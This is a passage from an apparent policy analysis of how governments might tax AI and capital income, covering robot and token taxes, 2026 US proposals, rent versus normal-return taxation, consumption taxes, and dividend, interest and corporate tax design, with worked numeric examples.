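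Economists usually add that taxing machines hurts workers by depriving them of tools that would raise their productivity and pay. According to TaxProf Blog, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel have argued that this reasoning no longer holds in a world of advanced robotics and AI. The economist Brian Albrecht replied that it holds as long as robots have not completely taken over work. They disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to work without people. The usual reasoning is safer to rely on for a tax that takes effect in the next few years.

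### Models in which taxing automation raises welfare

Several economists have built models in which production efficiency fails and a tax on automation makes society better off. Some of these models concern inequality, and others concern unemployment.

The inequality argument for taxing AI starts from the premise that the income tax cannot single out workers whose wages automation reduces. A tax on robots slows their adoption, which supports demand for those workers and raises their pre-tax pay. In the model of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), people already in routine jobs can no longer change occupation. A robot tax helps them while they are still working, and the best tax is zero once they have retired.

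*Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* reports that, according to Costinot and Werning (2023), such a tax should be between 1 and 3.7 percent of the price of a robot. At 3.7 percent, the invoice service that cost 95 would cost 98.50, and the employer would still replace the clerk. A tax of that size prevents automation only when the machine saves less than about 3.6 percent of the cost of the worker.

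The IMF staff doubt that the inequality argument carries over from robots to AI. They cite Thuemmel (2023), who considers machines that replace middle-skilled workers in routine jobs. Taxing such machines narrows the gap between the middle and the top but widens the one between the middle and the bottom, so the best policy could be either a tax or a subsidy. AI affects lawyers and programmers as well as clerks, which makes the effect on inequality even harder to predict.

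Beraja and Zorzi (2024) give a reason to tax automation that holds even if inequality is not a concern. Displaced workers need time to find new work, and many cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. An employer who saves 5 by replacing the clerk does not take that hardship into account. Automation therefore proceeds faster than is efficient, and a tax that slows it can do more good than harm. This argument applies only until workers have moved to other jobs. After that, the tax does its usual harm with no offsetting benefit.

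The IMF staff tested a similar idea in their own simulation. As automation spreads in the model, the government pays for unemployment benefits with a temporary tax on either automation or labor income. The staff compared average wages and unemployment over 15 years and varied how costly it was for displaced workers to move to new jobs. The automation tax reduced the rise in unemployment but lowered average wages by holding back productivity. Society was worse off with the automation tax than with the labor tax when moving was modestly costly, but better off when moving was very costly, even if the government placed no value on redistribution.

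The staff's own model therefore supports an automation tax in the kind of disruption that worries the IMF, and the staff acknowledge that faster and deeper disruption than in the past would strengthen the case. They still advised against a special tax on AI, mainly because AI is hard to define and can move elsewhere, and because the tax could hurt productivity. The model leaves out the first two problems by assuming that the government can identify automation perfectly and tax all of it.

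Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) also find that a robot tax can help, in a model where the labor market adjusts imperfectly. The tax is most useful against automation that barely improves productivity, such as replacing the clerk to save 5. But the IMF staff note that a robot tax is the best policy only if the government cannot freely change its general taxes on labor and capital. If it can, taxing capital more heavily relative to labor is enough to prevent excessive automation. A finance ministry that can get the IMF's recommendations through parliament therefore has much less need for an automation tax.

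In October, Georgieva saw no apparent effect of AI on the job market, so the main condition for a temporary tax, many displaced workers who cannot find new jobs, is not yet met. If governments wait until then to pass a tax, it may take too long. Oberson told Transformer that an internationally agreed AI tax would need years of preparation, and that governments could drop the plan if it proved unnecessary. A government could reasonably settle the definitions and collection rules now and leave the tax itself for later.

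### The 2026 proposals and what they would raise

American lawmakers have proposed many AI taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and automation, along with general reforms such as higher capital gains taxes. The table covers the US proposals with a stated rate. It draws on *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) and the brief by Wamhoff and colleagues.

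| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill by Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs | Value of tokens or revenue from AI services, whichever raises more | 2% of tokens or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | No estimate given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Revenue from the use of AI models | 3% | No estimate given |
| House bill by Andrea Salinas | Electricity used by data centers with over 1 megawatt of capacity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.76 billion a year |
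| Senate bill by Bernie Sanders | Stock of the largest AI companies | 50%, once | A public fund worth about $7 trillion |

These yields differ widely. The electricity tax would raise less than 0.04 percent of the $4.7 trillion in annual federal revenue that ITIF used in its calculations. A 3 percent tax on AI revenue would raise 1 percent of that sum if taxable sales reached about $1.6 trillion a year. The Sanders bill would raise far more, but it taxes ownership rather than the use of AI, and the tax is paid in shares. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or around $1,000 per American at first. This would give the public a claim on AI's profits without taxing each use, but the payments would depend on what the shares are worth.

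Other proposals have no fixed rate. Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, and the economist Simon Johnson support a tax on computing power, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which criticizes such taxes. In September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies and spend the money on worker programs and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*).

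The House token tax is the most developed attempt to answer the objections. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, a backer of the bill said the tax applies to the higher of two amounts so that companies cannot avoid it by redefining a token. Asked why Congress should not just raise corporate taxes, the backer said that AI use would grow along with unemployment, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI.

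A rate linked to unemployment would also resemble the temporary tax in Beraja and Zorzi's model, because it would fall again once people found work. But unemployment rises in every recession. The bill starts raising its rates when unemployment passes 5 percent, so a banking crisis could increase the tax on AI just when businesses most need to cut costs. A better trigger would combine unemployment with evidence that job losses are concentrated where AI use is highest.

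Ramzanali points out that a tax on revenue or tokens would raise money at once from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which owe no federal corporate income tax because they make no profits. But a company with losses would have to pay the tax out of its investors' money or pass it on to customers. Its shareholders may also be growing rich from rising share prices, which a token tax does not measure.

Raghuram Rajan, a former chief economist of the IMF, supports a token tax for a different reason in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*. American employers pay social security contributions for every worker but not for AI, and a tax on the tokens a company uses would offset that difference. Rajan would start with a low rate and raise it gradually as governments learn how it affects AI adoption. He also suggests a tax credit for training workers, with a third of its value available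 each year that a worker stays employed, even at another company. The government could let companies use the credit only against their token tax. Payments to foreign AI providers would be harder to track, but Rajan considers that problem solvable.

This proposal fits the IMF's call for neutrality better than most AI taxes do, because there is no reason to raise the token tax once it matches the extra tax on hiring. ITIF opposes any compute tax, even for this purpose. It argues that automation lowers prices, which increases demand and eventually creates jobs, and that governments should focus on training and unemployment insurance (ITIF, 2026). Rajan also expects lower prices to create jobs, but only if companies adopt AI because it is more productive rather than because it is taxed less.

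### Removing tax breaks that favor machines

A government can reduce the bias toward automation without defining AI by changing the general tax rules that make machines cheaper than workers. In the best-known estimate of this bias, from 2020, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo found that the United States taxed labor at 25 percent and equipment and software at 5 percent. The rate on machines was so low partly because the 2017 tax law let companies deduct the full price of equipment in the year they bought it. In 2024, IMF staff expected this rule to expire by 2026, but Congress made it permanent in 2025, according to Wamhoff and colleagues. The CBO's estimate of the tax rate on equipment is close to the 2020 figure.

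How much immediate deduction favors machines over workers depends on when the company pays for the machine. Wamhoff and colleagues compare a $500,000 machine, paid for over ten years, with an employee who earns the same total over that period. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, the company saves $105,000 in tax in the first year if it buys the machine, but only $10,500 a year if it hires the employee. With interest at 5 percent, getting the saving early is worth about $20,000. But if the company paid for the machine in full on the first day, this advantage would disappear, and Michel would be right that immediate deduction does not favor capital.

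The bias therefore comes largely from borrowing. A company that buys the machine with a loan deducts the whole price at once and the interest as well. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* finds that the US tax code subsidizes corporate borrowing for AI data centers in this way and so adds to financial risk. Limiting the interest deduction removes that subsidy for every kind of investment, without anyone having to decide whether a machine is AI.

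Payroll tax creates a larger gap. The American employer's share is 7.65 percent, or $38,250 on $500,000 of wages, and no one pays it directly on the machine. The real difference is smaller because the machine's price includes the wages and payroll tax of the people who built it. Cutting payroll tax would narrow the gap but also reduce revenue, so a ministry worried about its tax base would have to raise the money elsewhere, for instance by taxing the owners' income.

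In 2024, IMF staff asked governments to reconsider allowances that are more generous for labor-replacing software than for other assets. The research behind the October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* supports letting companies deduct investment immediately. The two positions are compatible if immediate deduction covers buildings as well as software and companies can no longer deduct interest. Taxes would then not influence which asset a company buys or whether it borrows to pay for it.

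Some American proposals would remove the tax break only for AI. Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden would deny immediate deduction to data centers, and Wyden would also tax their operators' gross receipts, Leddy reports. These measures are in effect AI-specific taxes, with the same mobility problem. Economists at the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, object that they would not apply to foreign data centers and could drive investment abroad.

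Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, over 40 times the expected yield of the electricity tax. But that figure covers all their tax breaks, and some of it is only delayed tax, because a company that deducts the full cost of a server this year can't deduct any of it later. Ending immediate deduction should therefore raise revenue most in the first years, after which the gain would shrink.

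IMF staff compared the tax treatment of software and computer hardware with that of buildings in 85 economies. Most countries, especially developing ones, taxed software and hardware more heavily than buildings. Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, Hong Kong and the United States were among those that taxed them more lightly. For most governments, making this part of the tax system neutral would therefore mean lowering the tax on software, which would reduce revenue.

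## Deciding which returns to capital to tax

A government that taxes owners rather than AI still has to decide which part of their income to tax. The normal return is just enough to make an investment worth undertaking, including compensation for its risk. Anything above it is economic rent. Economists broadly agree that rents are a good thing to tax, but they disagree about taxing normal returns. The heavier tax on interest and dividends that the IMF advised would fall on both rents and normal returns.

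### Splitting a profit into its two parts

The bicycle-repair firm in the household example made 15,000 a year on top of pay for the owner's work. Suppose the owner has invested 100,000 in the shop and would rather spend that money than invest it for less than 5 percent a year after tax. The normal return is then 5,000. The other 10,000 is rent, which the firm might earn because it has the only workshop near a busy railway station. The owner is also considering a second shop in a quieter street, which would cost another 100,000 and earn 5,500 a year.

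| | Existing shop | Planned shop |
|---|---|---|
| Profit beyond pay for the owner's work | 15,000 | 5,500 |
| Normal return (5% of 100,000) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Economic rent | 10,000 | 500 |
| Left after a 30% tax on the whole profit | 10,500 | 3,850 |
| Left after a 30% tax on the rent | 12,000 | 5,350 |
| Left after a 90% tax on the rent | 6,000 | 5,050 |

With a 30 percent tax on the whole profit, the existing shop stays open, but the owner does not build the planned shop because it would earn less than the owner requires. The government collects 4,500. With a tax on the rent alone, the planned shop is worth building even at a rate of 90 percent, and the government collects 9,450 from the two shops.

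This works only if the tax authority can tell rent from normal return, which is hard when investments are risky. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that a high profit may just be the reward for taking a risk. Suppose an investor puts 100 into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth is worth 1,050 after a year, so the investor has earned a normal 5 percent on the 1,000 and no rent. But the successful company on its own has returned 1,050 on an investment of 100, which is 945 more than the normal 105. A 30 percent tax on that excess takes 283.50 and turns the investor's 5 percent gain into a 23 percent loss.

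To avoid this, the government would have to pay the investor 30 percent of the shortfall on each failed company, which also comes to 283.50. Few tax systems do this. Most let a company carry its losses forward and deduct them from later profits, but a company that never makes a profit cannot use the deduction.

Rents from assets in fixed supply are easier to identify. Korinek and Lockwood list unimproved land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, the rare earth deposits used in computer hardware, and datasets that nobody can replicate. They advise caution even here, because mining companies can find new deposits if the reward is high enough. Rents are harder to identify in an AI company's wide profit margin on a popular model, because part of the margin may come from market power and part may repay years of research that the company would not have funded without the prospect of it.

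### Immediate deduction and the Fiscal Monitor

A government can tax rents without measuring them by letting a business deduct the full cost of an investment at once and then taxing everything the investment brings in.

Suppose a shop costs 100,000, the tax rate is 30 percent and the owner has enough other profit to use the deduction. Deducting the cost saves 30,000 in tax, so the owner needs only 70,000 of their own money. If the shop earns the normal 5,000 and the owner sells it after a year for what it cost, the owner receives 105,000, pays 31,500 in tax and keeps 73,500. That is a 5 percent return on 70,000, the same as without the tax. In effect, the government has bought 30 percent of the shop and earned 5 percent on its stake. If the shop earns 15,000 instead, the tax rises by 3,000 to 34,500. The increase is 30 percent of the rent, which is the 10,000 earned above the normal return.

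The IMF's October 2026 *Fiscal Monitor* favors this design for corporate taxes. Lawder reports the IMF's estimate that immediate deduction, combined with continued taxation of rents, could raise the long-run capital stock by 6.4 percent in advanced economies and 8.2 percent in low-income developing ones. GDP could end up 2.1 to 2.7 percent higher, which is a change in its long-run level, not in annual growth. In both groups the percentage increase in GDP is about a third of the increase in the capital stock, as a textbook model predicts when a third of national income goes to capital. The GDP estimate is therefore no more reliable than the estimate of extra investment.

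The Tax Foundation estimates that the permanent immediate deduction the United States adopted in 2025 will raise long-run GDP by 0.7 percent. The permanent deduction covers only research and short-lived assets. The law also lets companies deduct certain buildings immediately, but only temporarily, so the Tax Foundation expects no long-run effect from that part. Companies could also already take much of the deduction before 2025, so the estimate is consistent with the IMF's larger one. It is probably the better guide for a country that already lets companies write off equipment quickly. A ministry can also expect corporate tax revenue to fall at first and recover most of the loss later, which is awkward if wage tax revenue is shrinking at the same time.

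If a government combines this reform with the AI advice, it stops taxing the normal return at the company level but taxes it when shareholders receive it. Under immediate deduction, a company can pass on the full 5 percent return to its shareholders. If they owe 30 percent personal tax on it, they keep 3.5 percent.

This may have little effect on investment by a large listed company, because foreigners and pension funds, which do not pay the country's personal tax, also buy its shares. But it matters a great deal for the repair firm, because only the owner's savings can fund the new shop.

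One option is to exempt a normal return from the personal tax as well. Norway has done this for individual shareholders since 2006, with a yearly exemption equal to a low-risk interest rate multiplied by what they paid for their shares. At a rate of 3 percent, an owner who had put 100,000 into a company could receive 3,000 a year tax-free and would pay tax only on dividends above that. The allowance reduces revenue, which is worthwhile only if taxing normal returns does real harm.

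### The theoretical case against taxing normal returns

The main objection to taxing normal returns is that the burden grows with time. A person who saves 1,000 at 5 percent has 1,050 after one year, or 1,035 with a 30 percent tax on the interest, which reduces what the saver can buy by 1.4 percent. After 30 years the saver would have 4,322 without the tax and 2,807 with it, a reduction of 35 percent. This is equivalent to a 54 percent sales tax on what people buy in 30 years and no sales tax on what they buy today.

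In 1976, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz concluded that a government that can tax earnings at rising rates should not also tax some purchases more heavily than others. This holds if people have similar tastes and the amount they work does not affect how they divide their spending. Saving is a way of buying things later, so the same result rules out a tax on interest. If two lawyers each earn 100,000, and one spends it while the other saves for old age, a tax on interest takes more from the saver even though both had the same opportunities. The government can use the earnings tax to take more from lawyers and less from cleaners without penalizing saving.

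Kenneth Judd in 1985 and Christophe Chamley in 1986 reached a similar conclusion for the very long run. In their models, families plan for all future generations, and in the long run they hold capital only if it pays a certain return after tax. A tax on capital makes them accumulate less until the return before tax rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce and earn less. Judd found that the best long-run tax on capital is zero even for a government that cares only about workers who own no capital.

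Korinek and Lockwood adapt this argument to show how a reform could in principle make everyone better off. The government abolishes the tax on normal returns, replaces the revenue with a higher consumption tax, and adjusts the wage tax so that the reward for an extra hour of work stays the same. People then have more incentive to save and no less incentive to work. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that the proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that differences in their earning power stay constant over time. A worker who lives paycheck to paycheck would pay the higher consumption tax without gaining from the better return on savings.

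### Replies to the zero-tax results

Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (2020) that the zero tax often does not follow even from the models of Judd and Chamley. In Judd's main model, the best long-run tax on capital is substantial if people's willingness to postpone spending responds only weakly to the return on saving (an intertemporal elasticity of substitution below one). In that case, owners who expect heavier taxes later save more now to make up for the income they will lose, so the government can tax them later without shrinking the capital stock today. If the response is stronger, the best tax does fall to zero, but possibly only after centuries of high rates.

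Korinek and Lockwood describe an elasticity below one as the most empirically relevant case, though in a footnote about a different model. The Chamley–Judd result is therefore a weak reason to reject the IMF's advice. Straub and Werning showed only that these models do not rule out a high tax on capital, not that such a tax is right for an actual country.

In *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (2011), Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez recommend taxing capital income without exempting the normal return. One of their reasons is that tax authorities often can't tell capital income from labor income. If normal returns were untaxed, the repair firm's owner could lower their tax by overstating the capital in the business and understating their wage. Another reason is that people who can earn more also tend to save more, which violates the assumption of similar tastes behind the Atkinson–Stiglitz result.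 A government can then learn more about people's earning power by looking at their savings as well as their wages.

*AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) reviews further arguments of this kind. For example, a surgeon might save heavily for ten years and then work part-time, earning about as much as a nurse and paying about as much tax. A tax on savings makes that plan less attractive, so the government can tax high earnings with less risk that skilled people will cut their hours.

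Their argument about unequal returns bears more directly on AI. Suppose two nurses earn the same wage and have each saved 100,000. One earns 2 percent on her savings, or 2,000 a year, and the other earns 8 percent, or 8,000. A tax on capital income can take more from the second nurse, but a tax on wages can't, because their wages are the same. Such differences in returns are large and persistent in practice, as Andreas Fagereng and colleagues found in Norwegian records in 2020.

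How heavily to tax capital income depends on why some people earn higher returns than others. Bastani and Waldenström cite simulations by Aart Gerritsen and colleagues in which returns rise with the amount a person invests, and most people should pay a higher rate on capital income than on labor income. That result does not hold when returns instead reflect the same abilities that produce high wages, because the wage tax already reaches those. The case for taxing capital income is therefore stronger if AI mainly benefits people rich enough to buy into private companies before ordinary savers can, and weaker if it mainly benefits skilled investors. Bastani and Waldenström treat this as an open question.

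Another study they cite, by Özlem Kina and colleagues, estimates the effect of technology on the best flat tax on capital income. In its model, the best rate is 60 percent if machines raise the productivity of skilled workers more than that of others, and 48 percent if they don't. Both rates are far above what most governments charge, and both depend on the assumption that workers face wage risks they cannot insure against. The 12-point difference is more informative than either rate because it suggests that this kind of technology strengthens the case for taxing capital.

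Together the replies justify some tax on normal returns, but not any particular rate. The best reasons are practical. A tax authority cannot reliably separate capital income from wages or rents, and a wage tax misses differences in people's returns.

### The case for taxing consumption first

Korinek and Lockwood agree that wage taxes will fail if AI takes over most work, but they would turn first to consumption. They begin with a formula for the most a government could ever collect from taxing labor:

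maximum labor tax revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is the labor share, and ε measures how strongly people change their hours when take-home pay changes. With ε at 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, and 9.5 percent when it is 10 percent. The hypothetical country in the revenue estimates collected 21 percent of GDP from labor. If its labor share fell below about 23 percent, no tax rate on wages could raise that much.

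A consumption tax avoids this limit because people pay it whatever the source of the money they spend. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent levy on existing wealth. Under that consumption tax, someone with 100,000 in savings can buy goods worth 80,000 before tax. If they wait a year and earn 5 percent, they can buy goods worth 84,000, so the reward for waiting is still 5 percent. The tax therefore doesn't reduce the normal return, but it does tax rents when their owners spend them.

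The levy on existing wealth is efficient because people can't undo saving they have already done. It also falls on pensioners who saved out of taxed wages and are taxed again when they spend their savings. In the model, everyone receives an equal cash payment from the revenue to address the effect on poorer people. A government that raised its value-added tax (VAT), the main consumption tax in most countries, and used the revenue for other purposes would not get the same result.

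Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace all its tax revenue. They expect administrative costs and evasion to limit how far consumption taxes can rise. High rates also lead people to do more untaxed work at home, such as cooking instead of eating out.

Korinek and Lockwood's longer-term proposal is for an economy in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they earn. Consumption taxes would then raise little because little of the income would be spent. It could go unspent because AI systems pursue their own goals, or because a few human owners are so rich that they have no use for more spending. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government to someone deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about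 4 percent.

That rate applies to the whole capital stock and its output, so it is much heavier than a 4 percent income tax. If AI capital grew by 20 percent a year before tax, the tax would take about 24 percent of the year's income. With a different assumption about how willing people are to postpone spending, the same growth gives a rate of 11 percent rather than 4, so the result is more useful as a way to think about the problem than as a figure for a budget.

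Korinek and Lockwood disagree with the IMF about what to do now. The IMF would raise taxes on interest and dividends, including normal returns, while Korinek and Lockwood would strengthen consumption taxes and keep taxes on normal returns in a supporting role. Both would tax rents, and both reject taxes on the computing power and robots that businesses use, at least until AI systems absorb much of the economy's output.

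The disagreement narrows under two practical limits, and many governments face both. If a government can't raise its consumption tax further, Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on normal returns is better than none, because the first few percentage points do little damage to saving and pay for valuable redistribution. If a government has to tax rents and normal returns at the same rate because it can't separate them, they find that the best rate is higher than it would be without rents.

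A country without a national VAT, like the United States, has more reason to turn to consumption taxes than a European country that already charges a VAT of 20 or 25 percent. If AI's owners keep reinvesting most of their profits, a consumption tax will collect from them slowly, even before the economy resembles the long-term scenario. In a version of the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek and Lockwood present the move from taxing labor to taxing consumption and then AI capital more tentatively, as a possible path.

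Bastani and Waldenström do not settle this dispute because they set aside the choice between taxing income and taxing consumption. They conclude that governments may need to shift taxes toward capital if AI significantly raises capital's share of national income, but they saw no such rise in most advanced economies. After subtracting depreciation, labor's share in the OECD countries they examined ranged from 70 to 90 percent in both 1995 and 2021, although it fell in the United States. Those data end before companies began using generative AI widely. One sentence in their paper also mistakenly states that labor is taxed at a lower rate than capital in most advanced economies. If that were true, a falling labor share would raise revenue, but their argument depends on labor being taxed at the higher rate.

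The IMF's advice also favors other policies where the problem is not mainly one of revenue. It prefers data regulation for rents that come from control over data, and competition policy for concentrated industries. These measures could lower prices for customers, but they would also shrink the profits that a tax on rents is meant to reach, so a ministry that adopts them should expect less revenue from the tax.

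### Whether dividend taxes reduce investment

The harm a dividend tax does depends partly on whether companies fund new investment from profits or from shareholders. Suppose a company has 100 of profit and the dividend tax is 30 percent. If it pays the money out now, shareholders receive 70 and, investing it at 5 percent, have 73.50 a year later (ignoring tax on that interest). If the company instead invests the 100 at 5 percent and pays out 105 after a year, shareholders also end up with 73.50, so the tax does not affect the company's decision to invest. But if the company has no profit and asks shareholders for 100 of new money, the tax reduces their return from 5 to 3.50, and they may refuse.

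Danny Yagan used the 2003 US tax cut to test whether lower dividend taxes raise investment and pay in *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy* (2015). The cut lowered the top federal rate on dividends from 38.6 to 15 percent. It affected C corporations, whose shareholders pay dividend tax, but not S corporations, whose owners pay income tax on the profits directly. Yagan compared companies of similar size in the same industries, using tax returns from 1996 to 2008. C corporations paid out more to their shareholders after the cut, but their investment and their employees' pay did not rise relative to those of S corporations.

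The tax cut raised shareholders' after-tax share of a dividend from 61.4 to 85 percent, and the upper end of Yagan's range implies that this increased investment by at most about 3 percent. However, Congress had scheduled the cut to expire, so companies may have paid dividends while the rate was low rather than planned for the long term.

Sweden's 2006 reform shows that a small average effect can hide larger ones. It cut the dividend tax by 10 percentage points for companies with a few owners and by 5 points for those with many. In *Do Dividend Taxes Affect Corporate Investment?* (2017), Annette Alstadsæter, Martin Jacob and Roni Michaely compared cash-rich companies with companies short of cash, before and after the reform. Those short of cash raised new share capital and increased their investment relative to cash-rich companies, which paid out more in dividends. The difference between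 the two groups was larger where the tax cut was larger. Lower dividend taxes moved money to companies that had better uses for it, and a higher tax would probably do the reverse.

*Dividend Taxes and the Allocation of Capital* (2022), by Charles Boissel and Adrien Matray, examined a 2013 French reform that raised the tax rate on dividends from 15.5 to 46 percent for the owner-managers of one legal type of company. It compared these companies with others that the reform did not affect, and reported the more surprising result that owners cut dividends sharply and the companies used the retained cash to invest more. Economists have since raised questions about this analysis, so the American and Swedish studies are the safer basis for policy, and a ministry should check the journal's notices for a correction or retraction before citing the French study.

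On that evidence, a moderate rise in dividend tax is unlikely to cut investment much at established, profitable companies. Investment is more likely to fall at young companies that depend on new share capital, including many start-ups that develop or apply AI. An exemption for the normal return on newly issued shares would protect them at a lower cost than keeping dividend taxes low for everyone. None of these studies followed companies long enough to show whether heavier taxes reduce saving over decades, as the theory of normal returns predicts.

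### Inflation and the tax on interest

Interest needs separate treatment because part of it only compensates savers for rising prices. If a bank pays 5 percent and inflation is 3 percent, the saver's real return is about 2 percent. A 30 percent tax on the full 5 percent takes 1.5 percentage points, or about 75 percent of the real return.

| Interest rate | Inflation | Tax at 30% | Real return after tax | Tax as a share of the real return |
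|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 5% | 3% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 8% | 6% | 2.4 | −0.4 | 120% |

The couple in the household example earned 600 on a savings account that paid 3 percent. If inflation was also 3 percent, they had no real income from it, and the 120 they paid in tax reduced the real value of their savings.

This makes the IMF's case for higher taxes weakest for interest on ordinary deposits. Such interest contains almost no economic rent, and savers with modest balances rarely gain from AI profits. Inflation is less of a problem for dividends, since company profits tend to rise with prices. Raising all capital income taxes by the same amount would therefore put the heaviest real burden on people with the safest and least profitable assets.

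The simplest remedy to administer is a tax-free allowance for interest, large enough to cover an ordinary household's savings. However, it does nothing for larger deposits, and inflation erodes its value unless the government adjusts it. Taxing only real interest, as Mexico does for individuals, is more accurate. In the table's 5 percent example, the saver would owe tax on a real return of 2 percent and pay 0.6 percent of the deposit.

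Borrowers present the opposite problem. A business that pays 5 percent on a loan can usually deduct all of it, although the real cost is only 2 percent. If the government taxed only real interest but still allowed the full deduction, a business owner could borrow 100,000 at 5 percent and deposit the money in a bank at the same rate. The deduction would save 1,500 in tax, and the tax on the deposit's interest would be 600, so the owner would make 900 a year without saving or investing anything. A government that taxes only real interest therefore also has to limit the deduction to real interest.

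## Dividing the tax between companies and their shareholders

A government can tax a company's profit when the company earns it, when shareholders receive it, or both. Suppose a company earns 100 in a country with a 25 percent corporate income tax and a 20 percent personal tax on dividends. The company pays 25 and distributes the remaining 75. Its shareholders pay 20 percent of that, or 15, and keep 60, so the two taxes together take 40 percent of the profit. In general:

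combined rate = c + (1 − c) × d

Here c is the corporate rate and d is the personal rate on dividends. Adding the two rates would give 45 percent, which overstates the combined tax because shareholders owe no tax on the 25 percent of profit that the company has already paid in tax.

The formula assumes that the company pays out everything it earns and that all its shareholders owe the personal tax. Companies often keep part of their profits, which delays the personal tax. The assumption about shareholders matters more for choosing between the two taxes, because many shares belong to foreigners, pension funds and charities.

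### How countries relieve double taxation

The total tax on a profit matters more than the number of taxes. Critics call this arrangement double taxation because two taxes apply to the same profit, but wages also bear both income tax and social security contributions. A more serious problem is that the total depends on how the company raises its money. If an investor lends to the company instead of buying shares, the company can deduct the interest. A lender with a 20 percent tax rate then owes 20 on 100 of profit paid out as interest, half the total tax on the same profit paid as a dividend.

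Countries relieve double taxation in several ways. The table applies each to 100 of profit and a shareholder whose ordinary income tax rate is 40 percent.

| Method | Company pays | Shareholder pays | Total | Total if a tax-exempt pension fund owns the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 25 | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Lower rate on dividends (20%) | 25 | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Credit for the corporate tax | 25 | 15 | 40 | 0 with refunds, 25 without |
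| No personal tax on dividends | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Company deducts its dividends | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The United States taxes most dividends at a lower rate than wages, and Singapore generally exempts them. Australia gives shareholders a credit for the tax the company has already paid. If a company earned 100, paid 25 in tax and distributed the rest, a shareholder with a 40 percent rate would report the full 100 as income, owe 40 and subtract the 25. Someone with a 10 percent rate would get 15 back, so all resident shareholders end up paying their own rate. Several European countries had similar systems but abandoned them in the early 2000s, partly because European law did not let them limit the credits to dividends from domestic companies.

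Three of the methods take 40 from the taxable shareholder but very different amounts from the pension fund. Moving tax from companies to shareholders has the same effect. If a government cut the corporate rate to 15 percent and raised the dividend tax to 29.4 percent, taxable residents would still pay a combined 40 percent, but the tax on a pension fund's share of the profit would fall from 25 to 15.

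### The case for taxing shareholders

The best argument for taxing capital income at the personal level is that companies and their profits cross borders more easily than people do. In the corporate tax chapter of the October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, IMF staff estimate that raising a country's corporate rate by one percentage point relative to rates elsewhere reduces foreign direct investment into the country by a total of about 0.5 percent of GDP over three years, Anadolu Agency reports. Foreign direct investment is money that companies spend on setting up, expanding or buying businesses abroad.

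In a country whose taxable company profits equal 15 percent of GDP, the same increase would raise at most 0.45 percent of GDP over the three years. The country would therefore lose about as much foreign investment as the government collected in tax. Part of foreign direct investment consists of takeovers and transfers between subsidiaries, which build nothing new, so the two amounts are not equivalent. The loss is still substantial, and a personal tax on residents' dividends largely avoids it because foreign investors do not pay that tax.

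Tax cuts abroad can also shrink a country's corporate tax base. International Tax Review's *The IMF's new paper on spillovers*, commenting on a 2014 IMF paper, reports that a typical country's base shrinks by 3.7 percent if all other countries cut their rates by one percentage point. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* cites estimates that profit shifting costs governments between $100 billion and $240 billion a year. Taxing shareholders where they live is much less exposed to either problem.

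A residence tax also covers residents' shares in foreign AI companies, such as those the couple owns in the household example. It can tax shareholders differently according to their means, whereas a company pays the same 25 on 100 of profit whether its shares belong to a retired cleaner or a billionaire.

Part of a corporate tax may fall on workers, which would defeat the purpose of replacing lost wage tax with a tax on capital. Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch found in 2018 that workers bore, through lower wages, about half of increases in German municipal business taxes. Workers would probably bear a smaller share of a national tax on companies with large economic rents, because a business can move to the next town more easily than to another country.

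Claudio Agostini and co-authors used company tax returns from 16 countries to estimate that a small increase in the corporate tax rate would raise receipts in every one, even after companies adjusted the income they report, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Tax Study Finds Small Rate Hikes Raise Revenue in 16 Countries*. The *World Economic Outlook* chapter found that stronger rules against tax avoidance protected revenue while supporting output, Anadolu Agency reports. A country that enforces such rules therefore has less reason to avoid taxing companies.

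### The 15 percent global minimum tax

Since 2024, the global minimum tax, often called Pillar Two, has also given governments a partial defense against companies that move profits to low-tax countries. It is meant to make multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million pay an effective rate of at least 15 percent in each country where they operate. More than 140 countries took part in the OECD-led negotiations.

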